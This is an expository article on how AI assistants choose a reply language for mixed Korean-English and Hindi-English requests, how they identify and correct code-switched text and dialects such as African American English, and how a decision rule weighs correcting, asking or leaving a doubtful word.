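Others wanted more AAE from these tools. Two participants thought it would make the tools more inclusive, and even the woman who complained about the films thought AI should perhaps use AAE in some cases, if it avoided stereotypes. *My LLM might Mimic AAE (2025)* looks more closely at when speakers want this.

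The study used an old version of ChatGPT, but imitation has remained a problem. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared AAE from three models with interviews and tweets by native speakers, and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. Steering may help, since raters in the 2026 audit found far less exaggeration in the steered text, but they judged only whether a continuation sounded right. Someone who doesn't want a machine to speak for her community could object even more to a convincing imitation.

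## Mixed-language writing and guessing which language the user wants

Speakers of African American English disagreed about whether a chatbot should answer them in it, so copying the user's variety is not always right. The same is true for people who mix languages. Their language intent, the language or variety they want a text or reply to be in, may match only part of what they typed, and they rarely state it. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 real chatbot conversations in which users mixed Korean and English. Users stated which language they wanted in only 45 of these conversations (13 percent), and many of those were translation requests.

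### Mixed sentences and mixed requests

The researchers, at the South Korean university KAIST, then tested whether language models reply in the language users would expect. In one setting, called Simple, each request is a sentence that mixes two languages, and the reply should be in the matrix language, the one that supplies the sentence's grammatical frame. For example, "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" should be answered in English. The Korean words, which mean "warm-up set" and "exercise", are only nouns, while the word order, the verb and the small grammatical words are all English. "Meeting ke baad call karna" should be answered in Hindi, because "ke baad" ("after") and "karna" ("to do") give it a Hindi frame, even though "meeting" and "call" are English.

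In the other setting, called Complex, the user gives an instruction in one language about a text in another, and the right language for the response depends on the task. One user pastes an English passage about sampling bias and asks in Korean whether an AI wrote it. The answer should be in Korean because it is for the user, who chose to ask in that language. If the same user asked in Korean for a more detailed version of the passage, the result should be in English because it would replace an English text.

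GPT-4o produced the mixed sentences by inserting noun phrases from one language into questions in the other. Native speakers of English and Korean marked which language they would expect in reply, and the researchers kept the sentences where at least two speakers agreed. That left 258 English sentences with Korean words and 279 Korean sentences with English words. For more than 92 percent of the sentences, the speakers said a reply in the wrong language would make them ask again or name the language in later requests.

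The test leaves out some of the hardest cases. In a pilot, people often disagreed about requests to write something, because their answer depended on whether the word "essay" was in English or Korean. The researchers turned these requests into questions. A model that fails this test therefore fails on requests that most people find easy to interpret.

### Models that avoided English

The five models answered 60.9 to 85.8 percent of the mixed sentences in the expected language, and 57.9 to 68.0 percent of requests that combined an instruction in one language with a text in another. A model that always replied in Korean would have passed 52 percent of the mixed sentences and roughly half of the other requests, so the weakest results are poor. When the researchers added an explicit instruction such as "Respond in Korean", nearly all replies were in the right language. The models could write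 both languages but often failed to identify which one the user wanted.

Most of the errors went in one direction. The table shows how often each model answered in the matrix language, including in smaller tests with Chinese and Indonesian.

| Model | English sentence with Korean words | English sentence with Chinese words | English sentence with Indonesian words | Korean, Chinese or Indonesian sentence with English words |
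|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 37% | 42% | 99–100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24% | 9% | 17% | 97–100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75% | 79% | 44% | 97–99% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52% | 68% | 68% | 74–100% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57% | 32% | 31% | 94–99% |

In the most extreme case, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8 percent of the time when an English sentence contained Chinese words, but it almost never answered in English when a Chinese sentence contained English words. Indonesian uses the same alphabet as English, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation.

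These models leaned away from the dominant language, unlike the models that rewrote Indian English toward the dominant norm. Whether this helps speakers of smaller languages depends on what the user wanted. Someone in Seoul who writes a question in English and fills two gaps with Korean nouns may be practising English, or may need an answer to forward to an English-speaking colleague.

Older models more often had the opposite fault. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, describe models that answered Arabic prompts entirely in English, or switched languages for a line or a single word. They found severe language confusion in Meta's Llama Instruct models and Mistral's models. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, traced these switches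 to particular points in a reply and reduced them by editing a small set of neurons.

Developers may have overcorrected. Oh and colleagues compared versions of Qwen and OLMo before and after tuning on human or model preferences. The tuned versions replied in Korean more often, including when they should have used English. If that tuning rewarded models for answering Korean users in Korean, it could have trained them to reply in Korean to any prompt containing Korean. The comparison doesn't test this explanation.

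The size of the bias is also uncertain outside the test. The sentences are artificial, and for Chinese and Indonesian the researchers assumed, without asking native speakers, that users would want the matrix language. All five models are at least a generation old by late 2026.

### Letters and last words

The researchers examined which features of the English sentences with Korean words affected the language of the models' replies. The larger the share of Korean letters, the more likely the reply was to be in Korean. The language of the last word also affected the reply language, but the language of the first word did not. The question about warm-up sets ends in a Korean word, which makes a Korean reply more likely even though the word doesn't affect the sentence's frame.

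These are correlations, and sentences that end in Korean may also contain more Korean. Reordering the same words would separate the effect of the final language from the effect of the amount of Korean. For example, "Is a 워밍업 세트 needed before 운동?" and "Before 운동, is a 워밍업 세트 needed?" contain the same words, but only the first ends in Korean.

Asking the models to choose a language before answering did not solve the problem, and it made most of them worse on mixed sentences. More than 92 percent of the replies were in the language the model had chosen, so the errors usually came from choosing the wrong language.

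Spelling out the rule in the prompt affected models very differently. On English sentences with Korean words, it raised Gemini 3 Pro from 22 to 97 percent and GPT-5.1 from 24 to 41 percent, but lowered Qwen 2.5 from 75 to 26 percent. Adding four worked examples lowered Qwen to 3 percent. A company that switches its assistant to a different model would have to retest its prompt.

### Repair by preference tuning

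Oh and colleagues also trained OLMo 3.1 with direct preference optimization on 1,079 pairs of replies to sentences that mixed Korean and English. Only the preferred reply in each pair was in the matrix language.

| Request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence with Korean words | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean sentence with English words | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| English sentence with Chinese words | 32.5% | 49.1% |
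| Chinese sentence with English words | 97.4% | 95.9% |
| Korean instruction about an English text | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| English instruction about a Korean text | 47.9% | 43.8% |

The gain with Chinese is the most encouraging result because the training pairs contained no Chinese. The model apparently learned something general about replying in a sentence's main language. The training took few resources, but the model still replied in the wrong language to a third of the English sentences with Korean words.

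The model got slightly worse at handling English instructions about Korean texts (last row). The training pairs taught it to follow the matrix language, and that rule doesn't cover this case. A developer would probably need to add pairs in which the preferred reply depends on the task.

### What else could reveal language intent

The KAIST test gave each model only one message. An assistant built into a phone or an email program could use several other signals, though each can be misleading.

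Suppose an office worker in Seoul has drafted an English email to a client in Chicago and types, in Korean, "make this more polite". The revision should be in English, as the draft, the document's language setting and the client's address all indicate, even though the keyboard is set to Korean and all the worker's earlier requests were in Korean. If the worker then asks in Korean what the client meant by "circle back", the assistant should answer in Korean, and this time the keyboard and the earlier requests indicate the right language. The assistant therefore has to work out the task before it can tell which of the other signals to trust.

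| Signal | What it can reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Languages the person types in | Many people write Hindi on an English keyboard, and Luxembourgish speakers long had to borrow a German one |
| Document or app settings | The language someone chose for the text | The setting may be a default, or the right option may not exist |
| Earlier messages | The person's usual language with this reader or assistant | The person may write to the same reader in one language about work and another about family |
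| Recipient | A language the reader understands | Two bilingual colleagues share more than one, and a name or country is a poor guide to language |
| Task | Whether the result is for the user or will replace a text | "Write this up for my manager" may or may not include a translation |
| The text itself | The language or languages used so far | It may be a quotation or a few words long, and software may misidentify it |

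An assistant that learns from earlier messages may also misread the user's preference. If it once answered in Korean by mistake and the worker carried on in Korean to save time, the history would make it seem that the worker prefers Korean.

Most of these signals are even weaker for telling apart varieties of one language. A keyboard set to American English is little evidence of which variety a writer in Lagos wants, because the phone may offer no Nigerian option. An email to a manager in Pune is some evidence that the reader knows "do the needful", but the manager may report to an office in Chicago. When the signals conflict, an assistant may have to ask the user, which has its own drawbacks.

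### How software identifies a language

Language identification software guesses which language a text is in. The KAIST researchers used it to label the models' replies, which is fairly reliable when a reply is several sentences long and the two languages have different alphabets. The language of a user's message is often much harder to identify.

Many of these programs are built on fastText, an open-source tool for sorting text into categories. It breaks words into short sequences of letters, combines what it has learned about each sequence, and calculates a score for every language it knows. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

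P(language) = e^(score of that language) / sum of e^(score) over all languages

In an invented example, a Turkish sentence with some English words scores 3 for Turkish, 2 for English and 1 for German. Raising *e* to each score gives about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total of 30.2 gives probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent, raising one language's probability lowers the others', as if the text could only be in one language. A program that reports only languages above 30 percent would miss the English.

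Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, used that threshold with OpenLID, a program of this type, and tested it on 376 lines of Turkish and English from Twitter and an online forum. Nearly all the lines were mixed. OpenLID identified exactly the right languages in 2 percent of them, compared with 0.5 percent for a program called Franc and 7 percent for one the researchers built to score each language independently. They concluded that no current approach was adequate.

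A more promising method, MaskLID, identifies the main language, removes the words that could belong to it and then identifies the language of what is left. In a sentence that begins "ya deadline gelmişti çok büyük bir crash olmuş", removing the Turkish leaves "deadline" and "crash", along with some English from later in the sentence. But this depends on the software recognizing the language of single words. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, found that GlotLID, a program covering more than 2,000 languages, gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for a whole sentence but only 0.31 for a single word. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian, which was also its best guess for "same" and "lady" on their own.

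Training a similar program on single words as well as sentences raised the average for words to 0.50. Radoła and colleagues also stopped removing words in stages, because early mistakes affect later stages. In a sentence mixing French and Wolof, a language of Senegal, MaskLID had mistaken the French word "vraiment" ("really") for Wolof, which left too little French for it to recognize. Their version assigns all the words to languages at once, looking for the combination with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty for each language used.

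With balanced settings, the new method named exactly the right languages for 88 percent of sentences in one language but only 54 percent of mixed sentences. Other settings raised the score on mixed sentences to 67 percent but lowered the score on single-language sentences to 4 percent, because the program detected two languages in almost every sentence. An assistant with those settings would treat nearly every ordinary English email as bilingual. The researchers also left out mixed sentences shorter than 20 characters, which are common in chat.

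Some words have no single correct language label. *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* (2016) reports that people labelling Turkish-German text disagreed about whether "leggings" was English or had become a normal German word. Spelling can also make labelling harder. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a collection of mixed Hindi and English, cites a sentence that has most of its Hindi words in Roman letters but the English words "office" and "traffic" in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Language models often misclassified English loanwords written in Devanagari.

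### Dialects and close relatives

Dialect can also confuse these programs. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) found that they did worse on tweets associated with African Americans than on tweets associated with white speakers. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, proposed a simple measure of the gap:

gap = P(correct | white-associated tweet) − P(correct | African American-associated tweet)

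If a program recognized 95 percent of one group's messages as English and 85 percent of another's, the gap would be 10 percentage points. African American English (AAE) counted as English for this purpose, since it is a dialect of English. An identification error can do damage before any other tool processes the text. Someone studying opinions on Twitter might first discard everything the software doesn't recognize as English, and would then lose a disproportionate share of what Black users wrote. A writing assistant that made the same mistake might apply another language's spelling checker to an AAE message.

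Some sentences are correct in two languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") in Czech and Slovak. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collected sentences like this for four pairs of related languages and had speakers check them. GlotLID, a language identification tool, labelled 97 percent of the sentences shared by Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese and 2 percent as Galician. Both labels are correct, but an assistant that relied on them would give a Galician writer a Portuguese checker, which could mark words found only in Galician as mistakes.

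The identifiers usually labeled ambiguous sentences as the larger language, but not always. GlotLID split the sentences shared by Danish and Norwegian fairly evenly, and fastText's own identifier chose Slovak more often than Czech. The test sentences were about six to eight words long and selected to be ambiguous. A second sentence would often be enough to identify the language, and so would knowing which keyboards the writer had installed.

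Changing the alphabet caused far more trouble. When Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Serbian and other Cyrillic text to Roman letters, three of the four programs scored zero. The same problem affects Hindi written in Roman letters, such as "Meeting ke baad call karna". Burchell and colleagues note that OpenLID's training data contained no Indian languages written this way.

Better results on standard tests don't mean developers have solved these problems. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues had more than 80 volunteers label ordinary web text in 109 language varieties. The language identifier GlotLID had an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100 on a collection of professional translations but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers.

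General-purpose chatbots can't easily replace dedicated language identifiers like GlotLID. On samples from several test collections, GPT-5 scored 91.8 for 76 widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. For a group of African languages, it scored only 66.6, compared with GlotLID's 90.6. GlotLID may have had an advantage because some of the test texts probably resembled its training data, and GPT-5 is no longer current. Still, the gap suggests that speakers of smaller languages would be hurt most if an assistant relied on a chatbot to guess their language.

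### Correcting a sentence that switches languages

An assistant that recognizes both languages may still be unable to correct text that mixes them. *Grammatical Error Correction for Code-Switched Sentences by Learners of English* (Chan, Bryant and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "But the pay a little low", to which a corrector added the missing "is". When the Korean word 지불 replaced "pay", the same corrector left the error in place.

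*LLM-based Code-Switched Text Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Potter and Yuan, 2024) measured the problem using sentences from Lang-8, a website where language learners correct each other's writing. In the table, precision is the share of a corrector's changes that were right, and recall is the share of errors it corrected. F0.5 combines the two, with more weight on precision because a wrong correction is worse than a missed one.

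| Corrector | Text | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR | English only | 77.9% | 53.1% | 71.2 |
| GECToR | Mixed | 71.1% | 27.1% | 53.7 |
| T5 | English only | 62.0% | 47.2% | 58.3 |
| T5 | Mixed | 11.7% | 25.0% | 13.1 |
| Potter and Yuan's model | English only | 69.0% | 58.4% | 66.6 |
| Potter and Yuan's model | Mixed | 76.0% | 38.7% | 63.7 |

GECToR attaches an edit such as "keep" or "insert 'the'" to each word, so it can leave a Japanese word unchanged. Its main fault on mixed text was missing errors. T5 writes out the whole sentence again and can't represent the non-English words properly, so it can't reproduce them, whether or not it treats them as errors. About 88 percent of its changes to mixed text were wrong.

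Neither study counted how often a corrector treated a switch as an error. The closest figures come from a larger version of GECToR, whose changes to nouns were right in 29 of 45 cases in English-only text but 21 of 168 in mixed text. People often switch languages for a single noun, so some of the wrong changes may have affected switched words, but the totals don't show how many. There is still a clear reason to expect this mistake, because according to Potter and Yuan, datasets for monolingual grammar correction label switches as errors, so a corrector trained on those datasets would learn to remove switches.

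Both teams tried to train correctors to leave foreign words in place. Chan and colleagues took sentences with known errors and translated one noun in each. For example, they replaced "world" with 世界 in "What if human use up all the resource in the world?" The correct answer still makes "human" and "resource" plural but keeps 世界, so the model learns that a foreign word can stay. Training on such sentences raised F0.5 by an average of 1.57 points across five test sets with Chinese, Korean or Japanese words, without making the correction of ordinary English worse. The gain is small, and each result comes from a single training run. A model trained with Chinese words also improved on most of the Korean and Japanese tests, so it may have learned to tolerate language switches in general.

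Potter and Yuan had GPT-3.5 write about 73,000 mixed-language sentences, added errors to them and trained a version of GECToR on the results. It reached an F0.5 of 63.7 on mixed text, 10 points above the original GECToR. About 7 of those points came from the training and the rest from adjusting how readily the model makes a change, since the original reached 56.5 with a similar adjustment. The new model was somewhat worse on ordinary English, with an F0.5 of 66.6 compared with 71.2.

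These results apply to mixed writing in which the grammar is English. Most of the sentences came from learners of English who inserted a Japanese word, often to ask about it or because they didn't know the English one, so a corrector could leave the Japanese unchanged. "Meeting ke baad call karna" has Hindi grammar, so a program that corrects only English would have almost nothing to check. To help this writer, it would have to handle Hindi written in Roman letters and accept "meeting" and "call" as part of the sentence.

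### Editing toward one language

No comparable test of grammar correction seems to exist for everyday Hindi-English or Spanish-English writing, but studies of related tasks suggest what an assistant might do with such writing. In *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text*, Heredia, Labaka and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate mixed Spanish-English posts into plain English. "Hasta venir a plaza se siente like home" became "even coming to the square feels like home". Two readers rated a sample of the translations 4.6 out of 5 for fluency and 4.5 for keeping the meaning.

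Producing mixed text from English was harder. Fourteen people compared pairs of sentences without knowing who or what had written them. Sentences by real bilingual writers won 77 percent of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4o, given five examples, won 39 percent, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task won 55 percent. An assistant can therefore remove a writer's Spanish more easily than it can put natural Spanish back. But the researchers asked for the translations, so the study doesn't show how often a model would remove Spanish when asked only to fix typos.

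Models also have more trouble understanding mixed text. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, turned difficult factual questions into 16 mixed forms, including Hindi-English in both scripts. Scores fell by about 11 percent on average. Native speakers found the mixed questions more natural when the grammatical frame was not English, while the models scored higher when it was, though only by about half a point and mostly because of a few models. Still, a developer who chose training sentences by how well models handled them would tend to pick the ones that sounded less natural to bilingual people.

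Some developers treat mixing as a fault to remove. In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) tried to stop models from slipping into another language by accident. They gave a small Llama model texts that began in English and switched halfway to another language, then changed its activations to push the continuation back toward English. For texts that switched to Spanish, this reduced a measure of mixing in the model's output from 0.62 to as low as 0.11 and changed likely next words from "muy" to "very".

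That is useful when the Spanish is unwanted. But the switches were artificial and a return to English counted as success, so the method cannot recognize a writer who switched on purpose. In a tool that makes inline suggestions, it would keep offering English to someone who had just chosen to continue in Spanish.

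## When to correct, ask or leave the text alone

An assistant has to weigh how likely a form is to be an error against the harm of changing a deliberate choice or leaving a mistake. If it never changed a doubtful form, it would preserve every deliberate language switch, but it would also leave "recieve" in the Pune email. The harm of a wrong guess depends on what the user asked for, whether they can see the change, and who bears the consequences.

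| Case | What the user asked for | What the user could see | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone changes a name | Nothing; autocorrect was on by default | The word changing, if they were looking | The person with the name, and the sender who has to apologize |
| A Norwegian checker marks a permitted spelling | Help with mistakes | An underline, with the text unchanged | A pupil who gives up a correct word |
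| An inline suggestion completes an Indian writer's sentence | Nothing in particular | The suggestion, but not the words it displaced | The writer, whose essay may lose detail |
| A chatbot rewrites the Pune email | A more professional tone | A new version without marked changes | The writer, and colleagues whose phrasing now stands out |
| A chatbot continues a story in African American English (AAE) | The same tone and vernacular | The whole continuation | A writer who gets a caricature of her own speech |
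| A chatbot answers a mixed-language question | An answer | The wrong language, immediately | The user, who has to ask again |

A reply in the wrong language is annoying, but the user notices it at once and can fix it with one more request. Changing someone's name in a message that the user then sends is much worse, because the user may never notice and that person had no part in the exchange with the assistant.

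The user did not explicitly ask for a different variety of the language in any of these cases. The companies that choose the default settings suffer little harm from them unless enough customers complain.

### A rule from a calendar program

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) deals with a similar problem. Its example is LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Its choice depended on that probability and on how good or bad each action would be if the user wanted an appointment and if they didn't.

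The same reasoning works for a doubtful word. Let *p* be the probability that the word is an error, meaning that the writer would agree it is a mistake. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly changing a valid form and *M* the cost of missing an error. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then

cost of changing = (1 − p) × W

cost of leaving = p × M

Changing the word is the better choice when the first number is smaller than the second, which happens when

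p > W / (W + M)

If a wrong change is as bad as a missed error, the threshold is 0.5, so the assistant should change anything that is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong change is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.8.

Asking the writer interrupts them, and *Q* measures how bad that is. Suppose *p* is 0.68, as in the earlier example of a phone changing Seren to Serene, and that *W* is 4, *M* is 1 and *Q* is 0.3.

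| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the word | 0.32 × 4 | 1.28 |
| Leave it | 0.68 × 1 | 0.68 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The assistant should therefore ask. If it can't ask, it should leave the word alone, even though the word is probably an error. With these penalties, asking is best when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.925. The assistant should leave the word alone if *p* is lower and change it if *p* is higher.

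The harm done by an unwanted action or a failure to help is a matter of judgment and varies with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. A misspelling that hardly matters in a text to a friend might lose the writer an interview if it appears in a job application. LookOut let users set the levels of harm themselves, or choose the two probabilities at which it would start asking and start acting. A writing assistant could do the same with a slider that runs from obvious typos to every possible problem.

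### Bad estimates and unreliable answers

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. Suppose a checker that learned from American text gives "prepone" a 0.97 probability of being an error. The expected loss from changing it appears to be only 0.12, so the checker replaces it without asking. If the true probability for writers in Pune is 0.05, the expected loss is 3.8. A biased estimate therefore leads the checker to silently replace valid regional words even when the developer has set a high penalty for wrong changes.

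To avoid this, the estimate has to reflect the writer's variety of the language, and preferably the writer's habits too. LookOut started with about 1,000 sample emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and kept learning from each user's actions. An assistant could likewise lower *p* for "prepone" each time a writer kept the word, although it would draw the wrong conclusion when a writer didn't notice a change.

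The calculation also assumes that people answer correctly, which they may not if school taught them to distrust a local form. If half of the people who had written a valid form accepted the correction anyway, and each such mistake had a harm of 4, the expected harm of asking would be 0.3 + 0.32 × 0.5 × 4, or 0.94, compared with 0.68 for leaving the word alone. With these numbers, asking becomes the worse choice once more than about 30 percent of people with a valid form accept the correction.

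The wording of the question could affect the writer's answer. "Did you mean to write 'postpone'?" implies a mistake. "'Prepone' is common in India but may be unfamiliar elsewhere. Keep it?" gives the writer a reason to keep the word and a reason to change it.

### Making wrong guesses cheaper

One of Horvitz's principles is to limit the harm from poor guesses. Underlining a word instead of replacing it does this, because a writer who ignores the underline keeps the original text. If the loss from a wrong underline is 0.5 instead of 4, the threshold for marking falls from 0.8 to 0.33. At a *p* of 0.68, the expected loss from an underline is 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, if writers notice and fix the real errors. This is lower than the loss from asking.

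An underline sometimes does more harm than that. A pupil who trusts the checker may replace a correct word, which brings the harm back toward 4. Someone who sees a red line under their own name every day suffers a small harm each time. The assistant should therefore stop marking a form once the writer has chosen to keep it.

Another of Horvitz's principles is to do less when uncertain, but to do it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the date and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of inventing an appointment. An editor can similarly correct "recieve" and leave "prepone" in the same sentence.

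Each question burdens the user more than the one before. Suppose the first carries a penalty of 0.3 and the penalty rises by 0.1 with each further question. The fifth question would carry a penalty of 0.7, which is more than the 0.68 for leaving a doubtful word alone, so the assistant should stop after four. People who get too many questions may also stop reading them, and then their answers will be of little use.

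Asking who will read an email can settle several doubts at once. If the email has ten doubtful forms, each with a *p* of 0.68, leaving them all has an expected loss of 6.8. The question has a loss of only 0.3 and may resolve most of the doubts, because whether to keep "prepone" and "do the needful" depends on whether the reader knows Indian English. The assistant can then remember the answer for that reader.

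### Four requests

The table applies the rule to four requests, with invented probabilities and costs. The cost of each question is 0.3. In the Indian note, "do the needful" is not an error, so *p* is the probability that the writer would want it replaced. The assistant would underline the learner's phrase instead of changing it.

| Request | Form in doubt | *p* | *W* | *M* | Cost of changing or marking | Cost of leaving | Best choice |
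|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; an English email containing a Welsh name | "Seren has a cold" | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.1 | Leave |
| "Make this more professional", on an Indian English note | "do the needful" | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Ask |
| "Fix typos", on a text message in AAE | "he be runnin" | 0.02 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.92 | 0.01 | Leave |
| "Mark everything that isn't standard British English" | "discuss about" | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.025 | 1.9 | Mark |

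**The Welsh name.** The probability of an error, *p*, is much lower here than in the original Seren example because "Seren" has a capital letter and comes before "has a cold", where "serene" would make no sense. A keyboard that used only the letters would still put *p* at 0.68. It could then offer "Serene" as an option above the keys without interrupting the writer's typing.

How the assistant should edit the Indian English note depends on who will read it. For a manager in Pune, the assistant can tighten the sentences and keep "do the needful". For a client in Chicago, "prepone" is a bigger problem, because a client who misunderstands it may miss the meeting. Suppose the probability that the writer wants "prepone" replaced is then 0.6, and wrongly leaving it does 3 units of harm. Suppose also that a wrong change does only 1 unit, because the assistant points it out and the writer can easily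 reverse it. Replacing the word is better whenever the probability is above 1/4, so the assistant should write "move the review up to Tuesday" and mention the change.

If the assistant can't ask, or the writer ignores the question, it could make a light edit and state its assumption: "I kept the Indian English phrases. Tell me if this is going to someone abroad." Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice prevents only some of the loss, so the assistant would still need to compare its draft with the original before saying what it kept.

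A request to fix the typos in a text message to a friend is narrow. In "he be runnin late agian", the assistant should correct only "agian". The habitual "be" is correct AAE, and the friend will easily understand "runnin". In "we at they house", it is less clear whether "they" is the AAE possessive or a slip for "the". The friend will probably understand the message either way, so the assistant has little reason to interrupt the writer to ask.

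**The learner.** A learner has asked for strictness and can quickly dismiss an unnecessary underline, so missing an error is worse than flagging correct text. The assistant should still explain what kind of problem it has found. "Not accepted in British exams, though common in Indian English" is more accurate than "wrong", and it helps a learner who may later work with Indian colleagues. A strict checker must also know the standard well enough not to underline unusual but correct forms, such as "jassfestival" in Bokmål.

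### The case for correcting toward the standard

For many writers, leaving a non-standard form in place is a greater risk than wrongly changing it, although most of these examples treat a wrong change as worse. An examiner may deduct marks for "discuss about", however common it is in India, and an employer with many applications may stop reading there. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* cites research on discrimination against Black Americans based on their speech or writing at work and at school. It also cites evidence that negative stereotypes about AAE speakers bias language models' judgments of employability. An employer who uses such a model to sort applications could reject a letter in AAE before anyone reads it.

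Users know about these penalties and ask for help with them. Some of the Black Americans who complained about autocorrect valued the same kind of software for work emails. An assistant that ignored such a request in order to preserve the user's dialect would put its developer's ideas about language above the user's needs.

Lisa Delpit, an American education scholar, argued that schools owe pupils explicit teaching of the standard, because children from families that already use it learn its rules at home. A teacher who leaves those rules unspoken out of respect for other pupils' speech makes them harder for those pupils to learn. Similarly, an assistant that kept "discuss about" in a job application to protect Indian English might hurt the applicant's chances.

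This is a strong argument for offering the standard, and for suggesting it first when an examiner or employer will read the text, but a much weaker one for silent changes. Delpit wanted the teaching to be explicit, as it was in the Aurora University course. If an assistant corrects "discuss about" without telling a job applicant, the applicant may still say it in the interview.

When an assistant corrects a job application, it can tell the applicant what it changed and why. It could write, "I changed 'discuss about' to 'discuss', which is standard in British and American English." The applicant gets the form the employer expects, learns the rule and can still reject the edit. For a long text, the assistant should probably group the changes, since few people would read thirty separate notes.

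Letting users choose the variety also addresses the worry about paternalism, although a choice made under pressure is not entirely free. Someone who expects to lose a job over their dialect will choose the standard. But a single applicant can do little about employers' prejudices and shouldn't have to risk a job by trying. Employers, schools and the companies that build screening software are responsible for changing those prejudices.

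The argument for correcting text to standard grammar is weak outside formal settings. Someone texting a sister that the bus is late doesn't need standard grammar. A default suited to job applications will be wrong for most private messages, so the assistant needs to identify what kind of text it is editing.

### When AAE speakers want a model to use AAE

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a system should use in seven situations. These included AI assistants for work and for personal tasks, a customer service chatbot, autocomplete for emails and text messages, and an animated teacher in an online course. For each one, participants could choose to have the system always use Standard English, always use AAE, detect and match the user's variety, or let the user switch, or they could say they had no preference as long as it worked.

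More participants chose Standard English or a switch than the other options. They preferred Standard English for email autocomplete and for formal or task-focused uses. They were more open to African American English in casual and personal settings, and found automatic detection more acceptable in text messages than elsewhere.

These preferences suggest that an email program could reasonably offer Standard English by default, while a keyboard could follow the user's variety in messages to friends, with an easy way to change either. However, people can easily approve of a switch in a survey, and the results don't show how many would find and use it. Choosing AAE in a menu would also tell a company something about the user that they might not want to share.

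The survey asked about the language a model should produce, not whether it should correct AAE that someone has already typed. A person who wants an email program to suggest Standard English might still object if it replaced their own words. The participants came from Prolific, and 81 of the 104 had attended college, so they may not represent AAE speakers in general.

The same study tested whether models could write convincing AAE. Given two to five real examples, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral continued passages from interviews with Black Americans and from tweets. Without examples, the models often refused, ignored the instructions or wrote something that didn't fit. Another 228 Black Americans then rated the models' continuations and the original ones, without knowing which was which, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

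| Statement about continuations of the interviews | Original speakers | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains features of AAE | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| It sounds like something a Black American would say | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| It sounds like someone mocking Black Americans' speech | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |

The researchers conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the human speech, but they acknowledge that a model that seems to use far more AAE than real speakers may be exaggerating the dialect. One Mixtral continuation began "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", and a rater strongly agreed that it sounded like mockery. On average, raters disagreed that the models' interview continuations were mocking, but they slightly agreed that Llama 3's continuations of tweets were (0.14, compared with −0.79 for the real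 tweets).

These are old models, and they had instructions and examples that an ordinary user would not supply. Even so, the results fit the complaints of people who disliked ChatGPT's imitation of their slang. An assistant that recognizes AAE should leave it intact in the user's text, but that doesn't mean it should start speaking AAE itself.

### What AI companies say about editing and language

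OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets rules for how the company's models should behave. Under these rules, a model asked to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, should not change anything else. In a chat, it may tell the user that other changes seem warranted. For example, if a user asks a model to add type labels to computer code that contains a possible bug, the model should add the labels, leave the bug in place and point it out.

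If the request is "fix typos", this means the model should correct "agian" and keep "he be runnin", as it would under the decision rule. This is less helpful for "make this more professional", because that request covers style and the model still has to work out how much of the style the writer wants to change.

The document's advice on uncertainty is close to Horvitz's rule. OpenAI tells its models to look for the answer in the context first, and to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another Rochester. But if someone wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask for details, because a generic card would be little use. OpenAI also warns that asking for confirmation too often can lead users to approve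 everything automatically.

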